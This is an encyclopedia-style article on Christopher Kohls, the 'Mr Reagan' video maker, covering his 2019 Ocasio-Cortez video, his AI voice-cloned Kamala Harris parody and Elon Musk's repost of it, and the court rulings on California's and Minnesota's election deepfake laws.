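# Christopher Kohls, the creator of the "Mr Reagan" parody videos

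## Who is Christopher Kohls, and how did "Mr Reagan" find an audience?

Christopher Kohls is an American conservative video maker who publishes as "Mr Reagan" on YouTube and Facebook and as @MrReaganUSA on X. He is best known for a July 2024 parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, narrated by an AI imitation of Harris's voice, and for his later lawsuits challenging election deepfake laws in California and Minnesota. The channel was already more than five years old by then. Its best-documented earlier success was a 2019 video about another Democrat, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which used real footage and his own narration.

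How people describe Kohls's videos depends on their point of view. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), the non-profit law firm that represents him, told a federal court in Minnesota that he posts "humorous content commenting on and satirizing political figures". Scripps News called his work "conservative-leaning online videos". In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the judge ruled for Kohls, but wrote that the videos contain "demonstrably false information" and that Kohls considers them parody or satire.

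A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with software so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. California's lawyers gave the court much the same definition, covering both a likeness created digitally and one swapped with another person's. A parody imitates a person or a work, with exaggeration for comedy or criticism. A single clip can be both, and most of the legal trouble over Kohls's work comes from that overlap.

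The First Amendment strongly protects political satire, even when it is false or unfair. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court wrote that public debate may include "vehement, caustic, and sometimes unpleasantly sharp attacks" on officials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied the same principle to YouTube videos and posts on X, which it compared to political cartoons. Satirists can still be sued for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

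### The persona and its politics

Little is on record about Kohls's years before YouTube. According to The Glenn Beck Podcast's *Justice Democrats*, an interview with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Kohls "once took a crack at Hollywood" and then settled for success online. The producers' summary names no film, role or year. *The Puppet Masters Behind AOC Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez*, an article from the conservative outlet WND reprinted by the firearms site AmmoLand, introduced Christopher Patrick Kohls as an "actor, writer and political commentator". The men's lifestyle site BroBible referred to an actor "who plays the character of Mr. Reagan". These descriptions agree, but none includes a list of credits, and they may all come from Kohls himself.

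The channel's start date is unclear too. BroBible, AmmoLand and the conservative commentary site Liberty Nation all wrote about Kohls while the Ocasio-Cortez video was spreading, but none of them said when the channel began. It had more than 135,000 subscribers by mid-March 2019, which suggests it had been running for a while, though some may have subscribed because of the video.

The screen name refers to Ronald Reagan, the Republican president from 1981 to 1989, and Beck's producers described the politics of "Mr Reagan" as "Ronald Reagan-era conservatism". That phrase usually means low taxes, small government and hostility to communism. The interview topics they listed also included Kohls's complaints about online censorship and the "opportunistic nature of capitalism", which is a slightly unexpected topic given that description.

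Kohls's political statements are mostly about his opponents. He called the people around Ocasio-Cortez "very dangerous" in 2019 and described Harris as "so far left" in 2024. When critics called the Harris video deceptive, he told Scripps News that "Leftists need to relax." The closest he comes to a positive program is on speech. In Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-Deepfake Laws Target of Free Speech Lawsuit* (2024), Kohls said the California suit was meant to "defend all Americans' rights to satirize politicians".

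It is hard to say how much of this belongs to Kohls and how much to the character. BroBible's description suggests a performer in a role, but Kohls also gives interviews as a commentator under his own name and makes similar arguments in them. Any difference between Kohls and the character is not apparent in these public statements.

### "The Brains Behind AOC"

In March 2019 Kohls published "The Brains Behind AOC Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez". Ocasio-Cortez was then a 29-year-old first-term member of Congress from New York. She had been tending bar the year before and was already one of the most famous politicians in the country. The video had nearly two million views by the time BroBible wrote about it.

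Kohls opened by claiming that Ocasio-Cortez "is essentially an actress" who is "merely playing the part of a New York congresswoman." Justice Democrats, the group that had supposedly cast her, was a political action committee (an organization that raises and spends money on elections). Left-wing YouTube hosts Kyle Kulinski and Cenk Uygur founded it in January 2017 with veterans of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. Its strategy was to run progressive candidates against sitting Democrats in primaries.

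Kohls began his argument with how Ocasio-Cortez came to run. He played a clip from a Justice Democrats video in which Alexandra Rojas, the group's executive director, said it had put out a call for nominations in 2016, received more than 10,000, and found Ocasio-Cortez among them. In another clip, Ocasio-Cortez said her brother had nominated her while she was working in a restaurant. "They had a casting call," Kohls commented, according to AmmoLand.

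Kohls then argued that Ocasio-Cortez was performing a script. He compared remarks she made in 2018 with remarks that Corbin Trent, later her spokesman, had made in 2014, using the same talking points and economic figures. According to Liberty Nation's summary, Kohls also thought she sounded knowledgeable when someone had coached her and like a child when she went "off script". The supposed author of the script was Saikat Chakrabarti, her chief of staff and a co-founder of Justice Democrats. Kohls even claimed that Ocasio-Cortez had no influence on the Green New Deal, her signature climate and jobs proposal, which BroBible called unverified.

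Much of the recruitment story was true. Justice Democrats was proud of the process and had published the Rojas clip itself. AmmoLand, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the group endorsed 78 candidates in 2018, 12 of whom it had recruited, and that Ocasio-Cortez was the only recruit to win a general election.

The formal ties were also close. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2019), a conservative news service, found archived copies of the Justice Democrats website that listed Ocasio-Cortez and Chakrabarti as having "legal control over" the committee from December 2017. Business filings in Washington still listed both as its governors on March 8, 2019. That day, the fact-checking site Snopes corrected an earlier article, acknowledging that Chakrabarti had once been executive director of Justice Democrats (Kerr, 2019). So a viewer who checked Kohls's premises in mid-March would have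 found support for several of them.

Kohls dated the "auditions" to 2017, but Rojas dated the call for nominations to 2016, before Justice Democrats existed. The larger problem is that Kohls moved from claiming recruitment to claiming control, which nothing in the clips establishes. Ocasio-Cortez did not apply for anything or audition. Liberty Nation called Kohls "mostly correct," allowing for hyperbole, but its reviewer suggested "job interview" as a more neutral term than "audition." The reviewer added that every national politician has people who write speeches and research facts, and that a group so open about its plans could not fairly be called a conspiracy.

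The matching talking points are weaker evidence than they look, because a candidate who repeats her spokesman's lines may be reading a script, or may have joined a movement with a common platform and learned its arguments, as candidates do. Public clips can't show which explanation is right. Drafts or internal messages might, but the published accounts of the video don't mention any.

The governance records weaken Kohls's theory as much as they support it. If Ocasio-Cortez shared legal control of Justice Democrats from December 2017, she was one of the people in charge of the organization that was supposedly directing her. To reach Congress, she also had to beat Joe Crowley, who had held his seat for about twenty years and outspent her by $3.4 million to $194,000. She won the primary by 15 points. The other eleven recruits had the same backing and did not reach Congress, so that backing was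 not enough to win a seat.

Chakrabarti replied on Twitter that Ocasio-Cortez "runs her own Twitter/IG," which he called very rare in Congress, and that she knew the issues so well that she did "the communicating/framing herself." He had a stake in the dispute, since Kohls had named him as the brains. In the tweets BroBible quoted, he answered only the part of the charge about who chose her words and did not address who had drafted her policies.

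Snopes published its fact-check, "Is U.S. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez an Actress Playing a Congresswoman?", on March 15, 2019. Snopes was checking the claim that Ocasio-Cortez is an actress playing a congresswoman to push the Justice Democrats' agenda. That goes much further than saying Justice Democrats recruited her, which the group itself advertised. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks developed at the French research school EURECOM, lists the verdict as "not credible".

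OKC Times' *digging up dirt on congresswoman ocasio* (2021), a blog post hostile to Ocasio-Cortez, reproduced a milder version of the thesis in a first-person passage that the blogger credited to Snopes. The speaker asserts that Ocasio-Cortez presents the group's ideas as her own and that Chakrabarti's circle drafts her proposals, media answers and tweets. The speaker admits that it is "pure speculation" whether anyone also directs her votes. The passage closely resembles Kohls's argument, but the blogger did not name the speaker, so the admission can't safely be attributed to Kohls.

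The published accounts describe real footage with a narrator over it, so the video was not a deepfake by the definitions above. Kohls turned the metaphor of casting into a factual claim and did not present the video simply as a joke. He acknowledged that the idea sounded like a crazy conspiracy theory, then told viewers that the evidence was there for anyone to see.

### Audience, income and talk shows

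The next dated count of subscribers is from more than five years later. In his September 2024 complaint against California, Kohls reported roughly 360,000 subscribers on YouTube and 80,000 followers on X, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California repeated those figures in its October 2 order. The YouTube figure is a little over two and a half times the March 2019 number.

Two counts so far apart show little about how the channel grew between them. The later one dates from about seven weeks after the Harris video spread across X, so some of the growth may have been very recent. A reliable count for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, so it is unclear how many people who saw that video went on to follow the channel.

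Kohls makes a living from this audience, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The firm wrote in a press release that Mr Reagan "earns a livelihood from his content". In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), its page on the California case, it counted him among commentators who "rely on social media viewership for their livelihood".

YouTube pays channels that meet its conditions a share of the ad revenue from their videos and lets them sell paid memberships. X also pays some accounts with large followings. More views generally mean more money, and a video that a platform removes earns nothing. How much Kohls depends on each of these sources is not public. The firm's case page gives no total or breakdown by platform and doesn't mention sponsors or donations. The statement about his livelihood also comes from an advocate, and it helps a plaintiff to show that a speech law threatens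 income as well as expression. Still, the statement is plausible for a channel of that size, and such income gives Kohls a commercial reason as well as a political one to object when platforms take videos down.

Kohls also reached an audience through conservative talk shows. The Ocasio-Cortez video led to the interview with Beck, episode 46 of The Glenn Beck Podcast. Beck's producers introduced Kohls as the maker of the viral video and promised a discussion of the Democrats' "civil war", so the undated episode is most likely from 2019. Kohls also talked for an hour with Sebastian Gorka, a radio host who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House. Chartable's *The hidden charm of the real Trump*, the listing for that conversation, describes it as a preview of "the upcoming election" and a talk about what Trump is like behind the scenes, so it took place before the vote of November 5, 2024,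 though the exact day is uncertain.

A third appearance, on Newsmax's *Rob Schmitt Tonight*, can be dated to July 23, 2024, two days after Joe Biden left the presidential race and endorsed Harris. Media Matters (2024), a progressive group that monitors conservative media, transcribed the segment. Earlier in the program, Richard Grenell, a former Trump administration official, had advised Republicans to attack Harris's positions and leave her laugh and manner alone. Kohls disagreed completely. He asked, "Why not all three?" and called Harris "hilarious", "so artificial" and "such a phony".

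Kohls based part of that case on race, saying that Harris put on an act for Black radio audiences "even though she grew up Indian". The remark left out her father's side of the family. Her father came from Jamaica and her mother from India, and Harris has long identified as both Black and South Asian. The rest of his case was that Harris's style was fair game for comedy and that nobody would be able to avoid talking about it. Kohls posted the Harris video three days later.

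## How did AI tools enter the work, and what happened with the Harris video?

Kohls spoke in his own voice over footage of a politician in the Ocasio-Cortez video, but in the Harris video he used a software-generated voice so that the politician seems to be speaking. It is unclear when he started using such tools, though the Harris video is the earliest well-documented example. By September 2024, his lawyer was describing the channel's output as satire "created in part with AI-generated voiceovers" (Frank, 2024, *Plaintiff's Attorney Theodore H. Frank Declaration of Irreparable Harm and Notice*).

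### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning software learns a voice from recordings and reads new text aloud in it. Developers first train a program on speech from many people so that it can turn text into natural-sounding speech. A user then supplies recordings of one person, and the program represents the distinctive traits of that voice, such as its pitch, accent and rhythm, as a set of numbers. It uses these numbers to generate speech in that voice from any sentence the user types. The user can regenerate a line until the delivery sounds right, then combine the audio with images in an ordinary video editor.

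Cloning a voice was easy by the summer of 2024. The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer* noted that many commercial and open-source tools could already produce realistic clones. Politicians are easier to clone because hours of their recorded speech are public. Kohls confirmed to Scripps News that he had used AI for the voice but did not name the program. *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (2024), the sworn filing that opened his Minnesota lawsuit, states that the software used audio clips of Harris to read out a text Kohls had written.

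### Making the video

Harris's campaign released its first ad, "We Choose Freedom", on Thursday, July 25, 2024. Kohls posted his parody the next morning. He told Scripps News that he had worked on it for about 12 hours. His YouTube description, quoted in a fact-check by VERIFY (2024), called the real ad "clean and professional" and added, "So, of course, I had to produce a parody."

He kept many of the ad's pictures and its "Harris for President" branding but replaced the narration. He also removed images of Donald Trump and JD Vance and added images of Joe Biden, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies*. The finished video runs 1 minute 53 seconds.

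In the video, a cloned voice imitates Harris saying things she never said. It says she is the candidate because Biden "exposed his senility at the debate". It calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and adds that anyone who criticizes her is therefore sexist and racist. The fake Harris admits she knows nothing about running the country, which she considers an advantage in a "deep state puppet" (the "deep state" is a supposed network of officials who secretly control the government). She says Biden taught her to "carefully hide your total incompetence."

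The first real clip comes after the voice boasts of discussing insignificant things as if they were significant. It is from a March 2022 speech in Sunset, Louisiana, about rural broadband, in which Harris said "the significance of the passage of time" several times. Kohls trimmed the passage and marked the cut with a swish sound.

Next the voice says that her tricks include "trying to sound black", pretending to celebrate Kwanzaa, and imitating Barack Obama. Kohls had made much the same charge on Newsmax three days earlier. The real clip here is from July 22, when Harris, speaking as a former prosecutor, said "I know Donald Trump's type." Kohls leaves her words intact but uses them as a sample of her accent, which has nothing to do with her point.

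The last real clip is the most damaging. After the voice calls Harris's work on the causes of the border crisis catastrophic and her knowledge of international politics "truly shocking", Kohls cuts to her at the Korean border in September 2022, describing an American alliance with "the Republic of North Korea". She meant South Korea, and the White House struck out "North" in its transcript. Kohls shortened the clip with two more audible cuts, but Harris did make the slip.

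For the ending, Kohls borrowed "unburdened by what has been", a phrase from Harris's real speeches, and had the voice explain that "what has been" means Joe Biden. The video closes with a bleeped expletive, a promise of worse to come and a cackle.

In most of the invented lines, Harris confesses to something her opponents were already accusing her of. No campaign would run such an ad, which is the best evidence that the video is a joke. But a viewer who already believed the accusations would have heard little new.

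### Musk's repost

Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". On YouTube it also carried a notice that sound or visuals had been "significantly edited or digitally generated". VERIFY pointed out that Google, which owns YouTube, requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic content, so the notice was partly a condition of publishing there. On X, the text of Kohls's post included the word "parody", but the video itself had no disclaimer.

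About eight hours after Kohls posted the video, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared it in a post of his own. Musk wrote only "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji, so his post left out the parody label, which a direct repost would have kept.

Quartz reported that by Monday morning, July 29, Musk's post had almost 130 million views and Kohls's labeled post had 14.4 million. Users had reposted Musk's version more than 240,000 times by late September, according to Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who became his co-plaintiff in Minnesota. Franson was one of those users. A view on X doesn't mean that someone watched to the end, and some people saw both posts, but most of the video's exposure on X clearly came without the label.

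X had a rule against synthetic media that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". Scripps News and The New York Times both thought Musk's post appeared to break it. The rule had an exception for satire, as an Associated Press report carried in KQED's *Elon Musk Just Shared a Parody Ad With AI-Generated Clone of Kamala* (2024) explained, but not for satire that caused "significant confusion" about whether it was authentic. Some users proposed a community note, a crowd-written correction that X can attach to a post, but none had appeared by Monday.

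### Objections and replies

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, responded on X on Sunday, July 28, with a screenshot of a news story about Musk's post. "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal," he wrote, and he promised to sign a bill within weeks. He signed it in September, and Kohls sued. Legislators had introduced the bill in February, before the video was made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

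The same day, Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, objected that X had not labeled the video as altered. She warned that letting it go would unleash "an entire election season of fake AI voice and image-altered content", whichever party it helped. In March she had introduced a bill to ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates and require disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. A label might have satisfied her, whereas Newsom's post, read literally, condemned the cloned voice itself. Harris's campaign dismissed the video as "manipulated lies" and blamed Musk and Trump, without mentioning Kohls.

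Musk replied to Newsom that "parody is legal in America", attributing the opinion to an invented professor whose name is a crude pun. By late Sunday he had pinned Kohls's original post to the top of his profile. Visitors to the profile could then see that the video was a parody, but people who came across the viral post in their feeds still saw no label.

In a YouTube reply early on Monday, Kohls confirmed that he had used AI and argued that the video was obviously parody, with or without a label. On X he said he had marked his post clearly, and that Musk probably never imagined anyone could mistake it for a real ad. He told Scripps News that the video was "just a fun video" and that people who called it deceptive were "trying desperately to find a way to attack Elon Musk".

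Kohls later stated in the Minnesota complaint that he had made and distributed the video to injure Harris's chances and so influence the election. The wording follows the Minnesota law he was challenging, which applies to fakes made with that intent. Political satire often has the same purpose, and the admission doesn't make the video less of a parody.

By October 2025, Newsom was himself using AI satire to mock Trump and Vance online. Reason's *Gavin Newsom Loves AI Satire Now* (2025) accused him of having tried to stop others from doing "something incredibly similar". How fair that accusation is depends on how realistic his posts were, since in 2024 he had objected to a convincing imitation of a real person's voice.

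### Could viewers be misled?

No published survey seems to have asked viewers of the Harris video whether they believed it. VERIFY found that some commenters asked if it was real or made with AI. That shows some confusion, but people who ask are already suspicious, and a handful of comments can't represent such a large audience.

Two people interviewed by the Associated Press disagreed about whether the video would fool viewers. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the voice "very good" but expected most people to realize that it wasn't Harris. Rob Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, had a lower opinion of the quality but thought the video was more dangerous. He was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke, because the script repeated themes already circulating about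 her. Neither man had audience data. The technology newsletter Platformer criticized Musk for dropping the label, but its article *Welcome to the shitpost election* called it "fairly self-evident" that the video was a parody.

Kohls's side has been less categorical in court than he was on YouTube. In the Minnesota complaint, they called the narration "realistic" and the satire clear to "many viewers", and described what a reasonable person would conclude as "a matter of debate". The last remark was partly a joke at Newsom's expense, but it also had a legal use. The Minnesota law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and to challenge it, Kohls had to show that it might apply to him.

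General research on deepfakes partly supports the view that they fool fewer people than critics fear. In the California case, the plaintiffs' lawyers hired John W. Ayers, a public health and AI researcher at the University of California, San Diego, to answer the state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez. Ayers's 2025 testimony, *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, reviewed the three deepfake experiments that Alvarez had cited. In one, Dutch participants watched a fake clip of a Christian politician joking about the crucifixion, and their opinion of him fell only modestly. By Ayers's account, the deepfake in another did not deceive participants, and the third found deepfakes no more deceptive or persuasive than older kinds of media.

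None of these experiments used the Harris video, and Ayers was a witness for one side. Alvarez had also claimed that a deepfake can keep influencing people who know it is fake. Farid had said something similar about the Harris video, which he thought was more powerful because the words were in her voice. Ayers replied that the three experiments did not support this claim either.

He preferred correction by other users, citing a study of about 285,000 community notes in which adding a note roughly halved further reposts. That is good evidence that notes limit a post's spread once they appear, but Musk's post had no note through its first weekend and some 130 million views.

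Most people who heard the whole script probably understood that Harris had not recorded it, because the invented confessions are too extreme for a real ad. People who caught only a few seconds of Musk's post while scrolling were the most likely to be fooled, since it had no title to show that the video was a parody. Viewers who recognized the narration as fake might easily have assumed that the real clip of the North Korea slip was fake too.

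### Later videos, labels and "MAGA Man"

Kohls posted a second Harris parody on July 31. On August 9 he posted an imaginary phone call between Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, with both voices generated by AI. "Harris" tells Walz that "we're both radical communists" and then lists his political liabilities. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's web page about the Minnesota case, shows a still marked as approved by Musk's imaginary professor.

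The fullest list of this work is in a March 2025 court brief by Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025). It lists six mock Harris campaign ads from the 2024 election that used her cloned voice. Kohls also made a video of a speech in which Elizabeth Warren endorses Harris, a mock ad about Biden's gaffes, and a video of Newsom defending California's new restrictions. Some of these other videos may not contain AI material, since the brief says only that "many" do. An earlier press release, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HLLI Sues California to Protect Free Speech Rights of “Mr Reagan”* (2024), mentioned "dozens" of videos that the California law would affect but did not list them.

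Kohls labeled all the videos named in the brief as parody except the Biden ad, but he objects to the government dictating the label. California's law required a notice on screen throughout a video, in type at least as large as any other text in it. Frank told the court that complying would mean making a new video containing only the notice, and Kohls said he would not use the notice. A Minnesota court found that his own shorter label kept his videos outside that state's law.

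Kohls has said little in public about AI as an artistic tool. His lawyers present it as a new tool for an old purpose. The Minnesota complaint compares his work with *The First Family*, the comedian Vaughn Meader's hit album of John F. Kennedy impressions, which won a Grammy in 1963. The comparison is fair as to purpose, but Meader's name was on the record, and even a good impression usually sounds a little different from its subject. Weissman objects to deepfakes because they remove that difference. He told the Los Angeles Times that a politician can dispute an opponent's accusation but has a much harder time explaining away what looks like a recording of their own words.

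By 2025 Kohls was also using AI to generate retro-style pictures for "MAGA Man", a video comic series, which he discussed on a podcast hosted by the retired Air Force general Blaine Holt. In his episode notes, *Maga Man Rising* (2025), Holt presents the series as the story of Trump's "America First" movement, told as entertainment to reach people across generations. He calls it "cultural warfare" and says that Kohls is "weaponizing AI Art". These are promotional phrases from a sympathetic host, and independent accounts of the series, or of any AI work by Kohls since, are hard to find. The comic avoids the main complaint about the Harris video, because hardly anyone would mistake a drawing for a recording.

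## What did Kohls challenge in California, and what did the courts decide?

Kohls sued California on September 17, 2024, minutes after Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 let candidates, officials and recipients sue people who distribute deceptive election media. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label it. In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. California appealed the AB 2655 ruling, and the appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

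### What the two laws required

Both laws covered "materially deceptive content", meaning audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. A fake of a candidate counted only if it was "reasonably likely" to damage the candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects", and a fake of an election official only if it was likely to undermine confidence in the result.

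The laws differed in most other respects. The details below come from the October 2024 order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California and from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Those on AB 2655 also come from the plaintiffs' appeal brief, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

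| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anyone who knowingly distributed the content with malice | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
| What they had to do | Not distribute it | Give Californians a way to report it, answer within 36 hours, and remove or label it within 72 |
| When | From 120 days before any California election, and for some content until 60 days after | Removal from 120 days before an election and labels from six months before; for some content, until 60 days after |
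| Who could sue | Candidates, election officials, the state and anyone who received the content | Candidates and officials who had reported the content, and state and local government lawyers |
| What they could win | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Court orders |
| Satire and parody | Allowed only with a label | Exempt, but undefined |
| Start date | September 17, 2024 | January 1, 2025 |

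Both bills date from February 2024, before the Harris video, so the video can't have been the reason legislators wrote them. Kohls's side still presents the laws as a reaction to it. *Rumble v. Bonta* (2025), a press release from Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents three of the other plaintiffs, accused the legislature of "fast-tracking two bills" after Newsom's post. Mendez also wrote in his first order that legislators enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes.

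The video may well have changed AB 2839, though. The bill exempted satire and parody until legislators struck the exemption on August 23, four weeks after Kohls posted the video. The final law let satirists publish only with a label. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the legislature made this change in coordination with Newsom's office. The institute is on Kohls's side of the case, and the timing is consistent with its account but doesn't prove it.

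### The label that would not fit

AB 2839 required the notice to stay on screen for the entire video and match the size of the largest other text, even if that text appeared for only a second.

Suppose Kohls published a captioned version of the Harris video in which the largest text, "Harris for President", stretched across the frame. That text has 20 characters, while a notice such as "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" has 64. At the same size, the notice would need four lines and would cover the captions and most of the picture in a widescreen frame from start to finish.

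Kohls told the court that the notice would block his entire frame, and Mendez accepted that it would make the video "almost unviewable". Kohls could have made the notice smaller by shrinking all the other text on the screen, but then the law would also have dictated his layout. California had a reason to want large type, since viewers easily miss a small notice, but the rule it chose didn't account for how much of the picture would be left.

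### The arguments

Kohls argued that AB 2839 punished political speech because of its content, covered far more than harmful lies, and used terms too subjective for anyone to follow. He also argued that the law's labeling requirement forced him to say something he otherwise wouldn't.

California replied that AB 2839 reached only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. It relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals but left room to punish some harmful lies. The state added that the law covered only content that passed for a real record, and that satirists could still publish with a label. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that the state defended AB 2655 in similar terms.

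The two sides disagreed most about what counts as harm. If damage to an election is enough, a state can punish a convincing fake before anyone shows that it deceived a voter or injured a candidate. Mendez read *Alvarez* more narrowly, as recognizing only harms the law already dealt with, such as invasion of privacy or lying to government officials. He did not think "electoral integrity" was one of them.

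The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting California that compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and against using someone's likeness without permission. The comparison was promising because the harm those laws address comes from the imitation itself. But the group conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez quoted the concession in his August 29 judgment.

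### The October 2024 injunction

On October 2, about two weeks after Kohls filed the case, Mendez granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement of a law while the case continues. Kohls had to show that he would probably win, that he would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored him. Showing that he would probably win largely satisfied the other requirements, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. California did not dispute that Kohls had standing, meaning that he faced a real injury from the law.

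AB 2839 singled out speech about elections and treated it differently depending on whether it was true, so Mendez applied strict scrutiny. Under this test, the hardest in constitutional law, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law went much further than necessary.

Mendez objected in part to the phrase "reasonably likely" to harm, whereas defamation law deals with actual damage to a reputation. He gave the example of AI-generated estimates of voter turnout, which someone might call false content that undermines confidence in an election. He called most of AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought California had less restrictive options, including answering false speech with more speech, relying on lawsuits already available for defamation or invasion of privacy,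 and writing a narrower labeling rule.

In his order, Mendez overstated the precedent when he cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* for the idea that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* does protect criticism of the government from libel suits, but it also lets an individual official win damages for a defamatory statement that the speaker knew was false. A deepfake of a named candidate is more like a false statement about an individual official, and AB 2839 did require malice. The result doesn't depend on this passage, since Mendez also noted that the targets of deepfakes could still sue for defamation.

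Mendez left one part of AB 2839 in force, the requirement that audio-only recordings include a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end, and at two-minute intervals in between. He considered this reasonable, although neither side had specifically raised it. An audio-only version of the Harris video would have needed just two notices, because the video runs for less than two minutes.

California did not appeal the injunction. The Los Angeles Times noted that a separate state law still required candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in ads. The injunction therefore mainly benefited individuals like Kohls.

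### Section 230 and the platforms

The court then combined Kohls's case with several others. The new plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site; Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and blogger; the video platform Rumble; and Musk's company X Corp. Rickert, a fan of Kohls, wanted to repost the Harris video but held back because of AB 2655. She also held back AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump running from the police.

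California agreed not to enforce AB 2839 against The Babylon Bee and Rickert, or AB 2655 against Rumble, while the litigation continued. Both sides asked for summary judgment, which decides a claim without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. Mendez heard their arguments on August 5, 2025.

On August 20 the judge entered judgment against AB 2655 and permanently barred California from enforcing it against X Corp. and Rumble. Section 230 applies when a claim would treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Rumble was clearly an online service whose users provided the videos, so the dispute was over whether AB 2655 treated Rumble as their publisher.

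Mendez held that it did, because deciding whether to take something down is a publisher's basic job and adding a label is much like editing. The reporting system existed to trigger removals and labels, so it failed for the same reason. It also conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that provide tools for restricting access to material.

The legislature had reason to expect the ruling. The February 2024 version of AB 2655 expressly preserved Section 230 rights, but legislators removed that language in the next version, in March. The state Senate's judiciary committee later predicted a Section 230 challenge.

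Mendez also worried about how platforms would respond. California would have at least 866 candidates in 2026, and the law's undefined term "elected official" might cover hundreds of thousands of people nationwide. A platform would need to know what each of them had really said. Rumble reviews videos by hand and receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. AB 2655 had no penalty for removing too much, so the safest response to a report would often be to delete the video, even if it was exempt as satire.

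On August 28 the court declined to decide the claims against AB 2655 by Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, because California had promised not to enforce the law against any online service covered by Section 230. His lawyers' case page reports that the court "did not address that law", which is true of his claims but not of the case as a whole. California's promise lasts only as long as the Section 230 judgment, so Kohls can press his free speech claims against AB 2655 if an appeals court throws that judgment out.

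### The judgment against AB 2839

The next day, Mendez granted summary judgment against AB 2839. He again applied strict scrutiny, as both sides agreed he should, and added a reason he had not developed in the October order. AB 2839 punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that helped. Someone could be sued over a fake of Harris confessing to incompetence, but not over an equally convincing fake of her making a brilliant speech. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as especially suspect.

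Kohls objected just as strongly to the number of people who could sue. A defamation plaintiff is normally the person whose reputation suffered, but AB 2839 let anyone who received a video sue its maker or someone who had only republished it. A hostile viewer who had suffered no harm could make a satirist pay for a lawyer.

Mendez agreed with California that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the 2024 robocalls that used a fake Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. He suggested several narrower laws that might survive, such as one letting only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue, or one banning false statements about when, where or how to vote. The second could cover the New Hampshire calls without restricting the Harris video.

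The evidence about counterspeech was less clear. The state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez, testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. Ayers replied for the plaintiffs that users were already correcting false posts through X's community notes and its chatbot, Grok. Mendez found that California had no substantial evidence that these less restrictive methods would fail. The Harris video cuts against that finding, since no community note slowed Musk's post in its first weekend. But California had the burden of proof under strict scrutiny, and one example was not enough to meet it.

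California also argued that AB 2839 only required satirists to add a disclaimer. Mendez answered that a compelled disclaimer would "kill the joke", and found that this burden alone was enough to defeat the requirement. The October order had left open a more modest label, so he may object less to labels in general than to one that ruins the work.

The last ground was vagueness. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids, and the term "electoral prospects" gave them little guidance. Newsom had wanted videos like the Harris one to be illegal, but a year later, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state's lawyers could not say whether that video violated AB 2839.

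This time Mendez struck down all of AB 2839, including the audio-only rule he had left in place in October, and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs.

### The appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025 (No. 25-6138). The issues in the Alliance Defending Freedom brief concern only AB 2655, so the judgment against AB 2839 appears to stand unchallenged.

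California filed its opening brief in January 2026, asking the court to reinstate AB 2655. The state argues that the law doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice about the covered content. This argument is not very convincing, because Section 230 protects exactly that choice.

Its argument about monitoring is better. Courts have held that Section 230 blocks duties to monitor users' posts, and California says platforms need only respond to reports. But AB 2655 also required them to find and remove copies "identical or substantially similar" to content they had already taken down, which is hard to do without searching posts.

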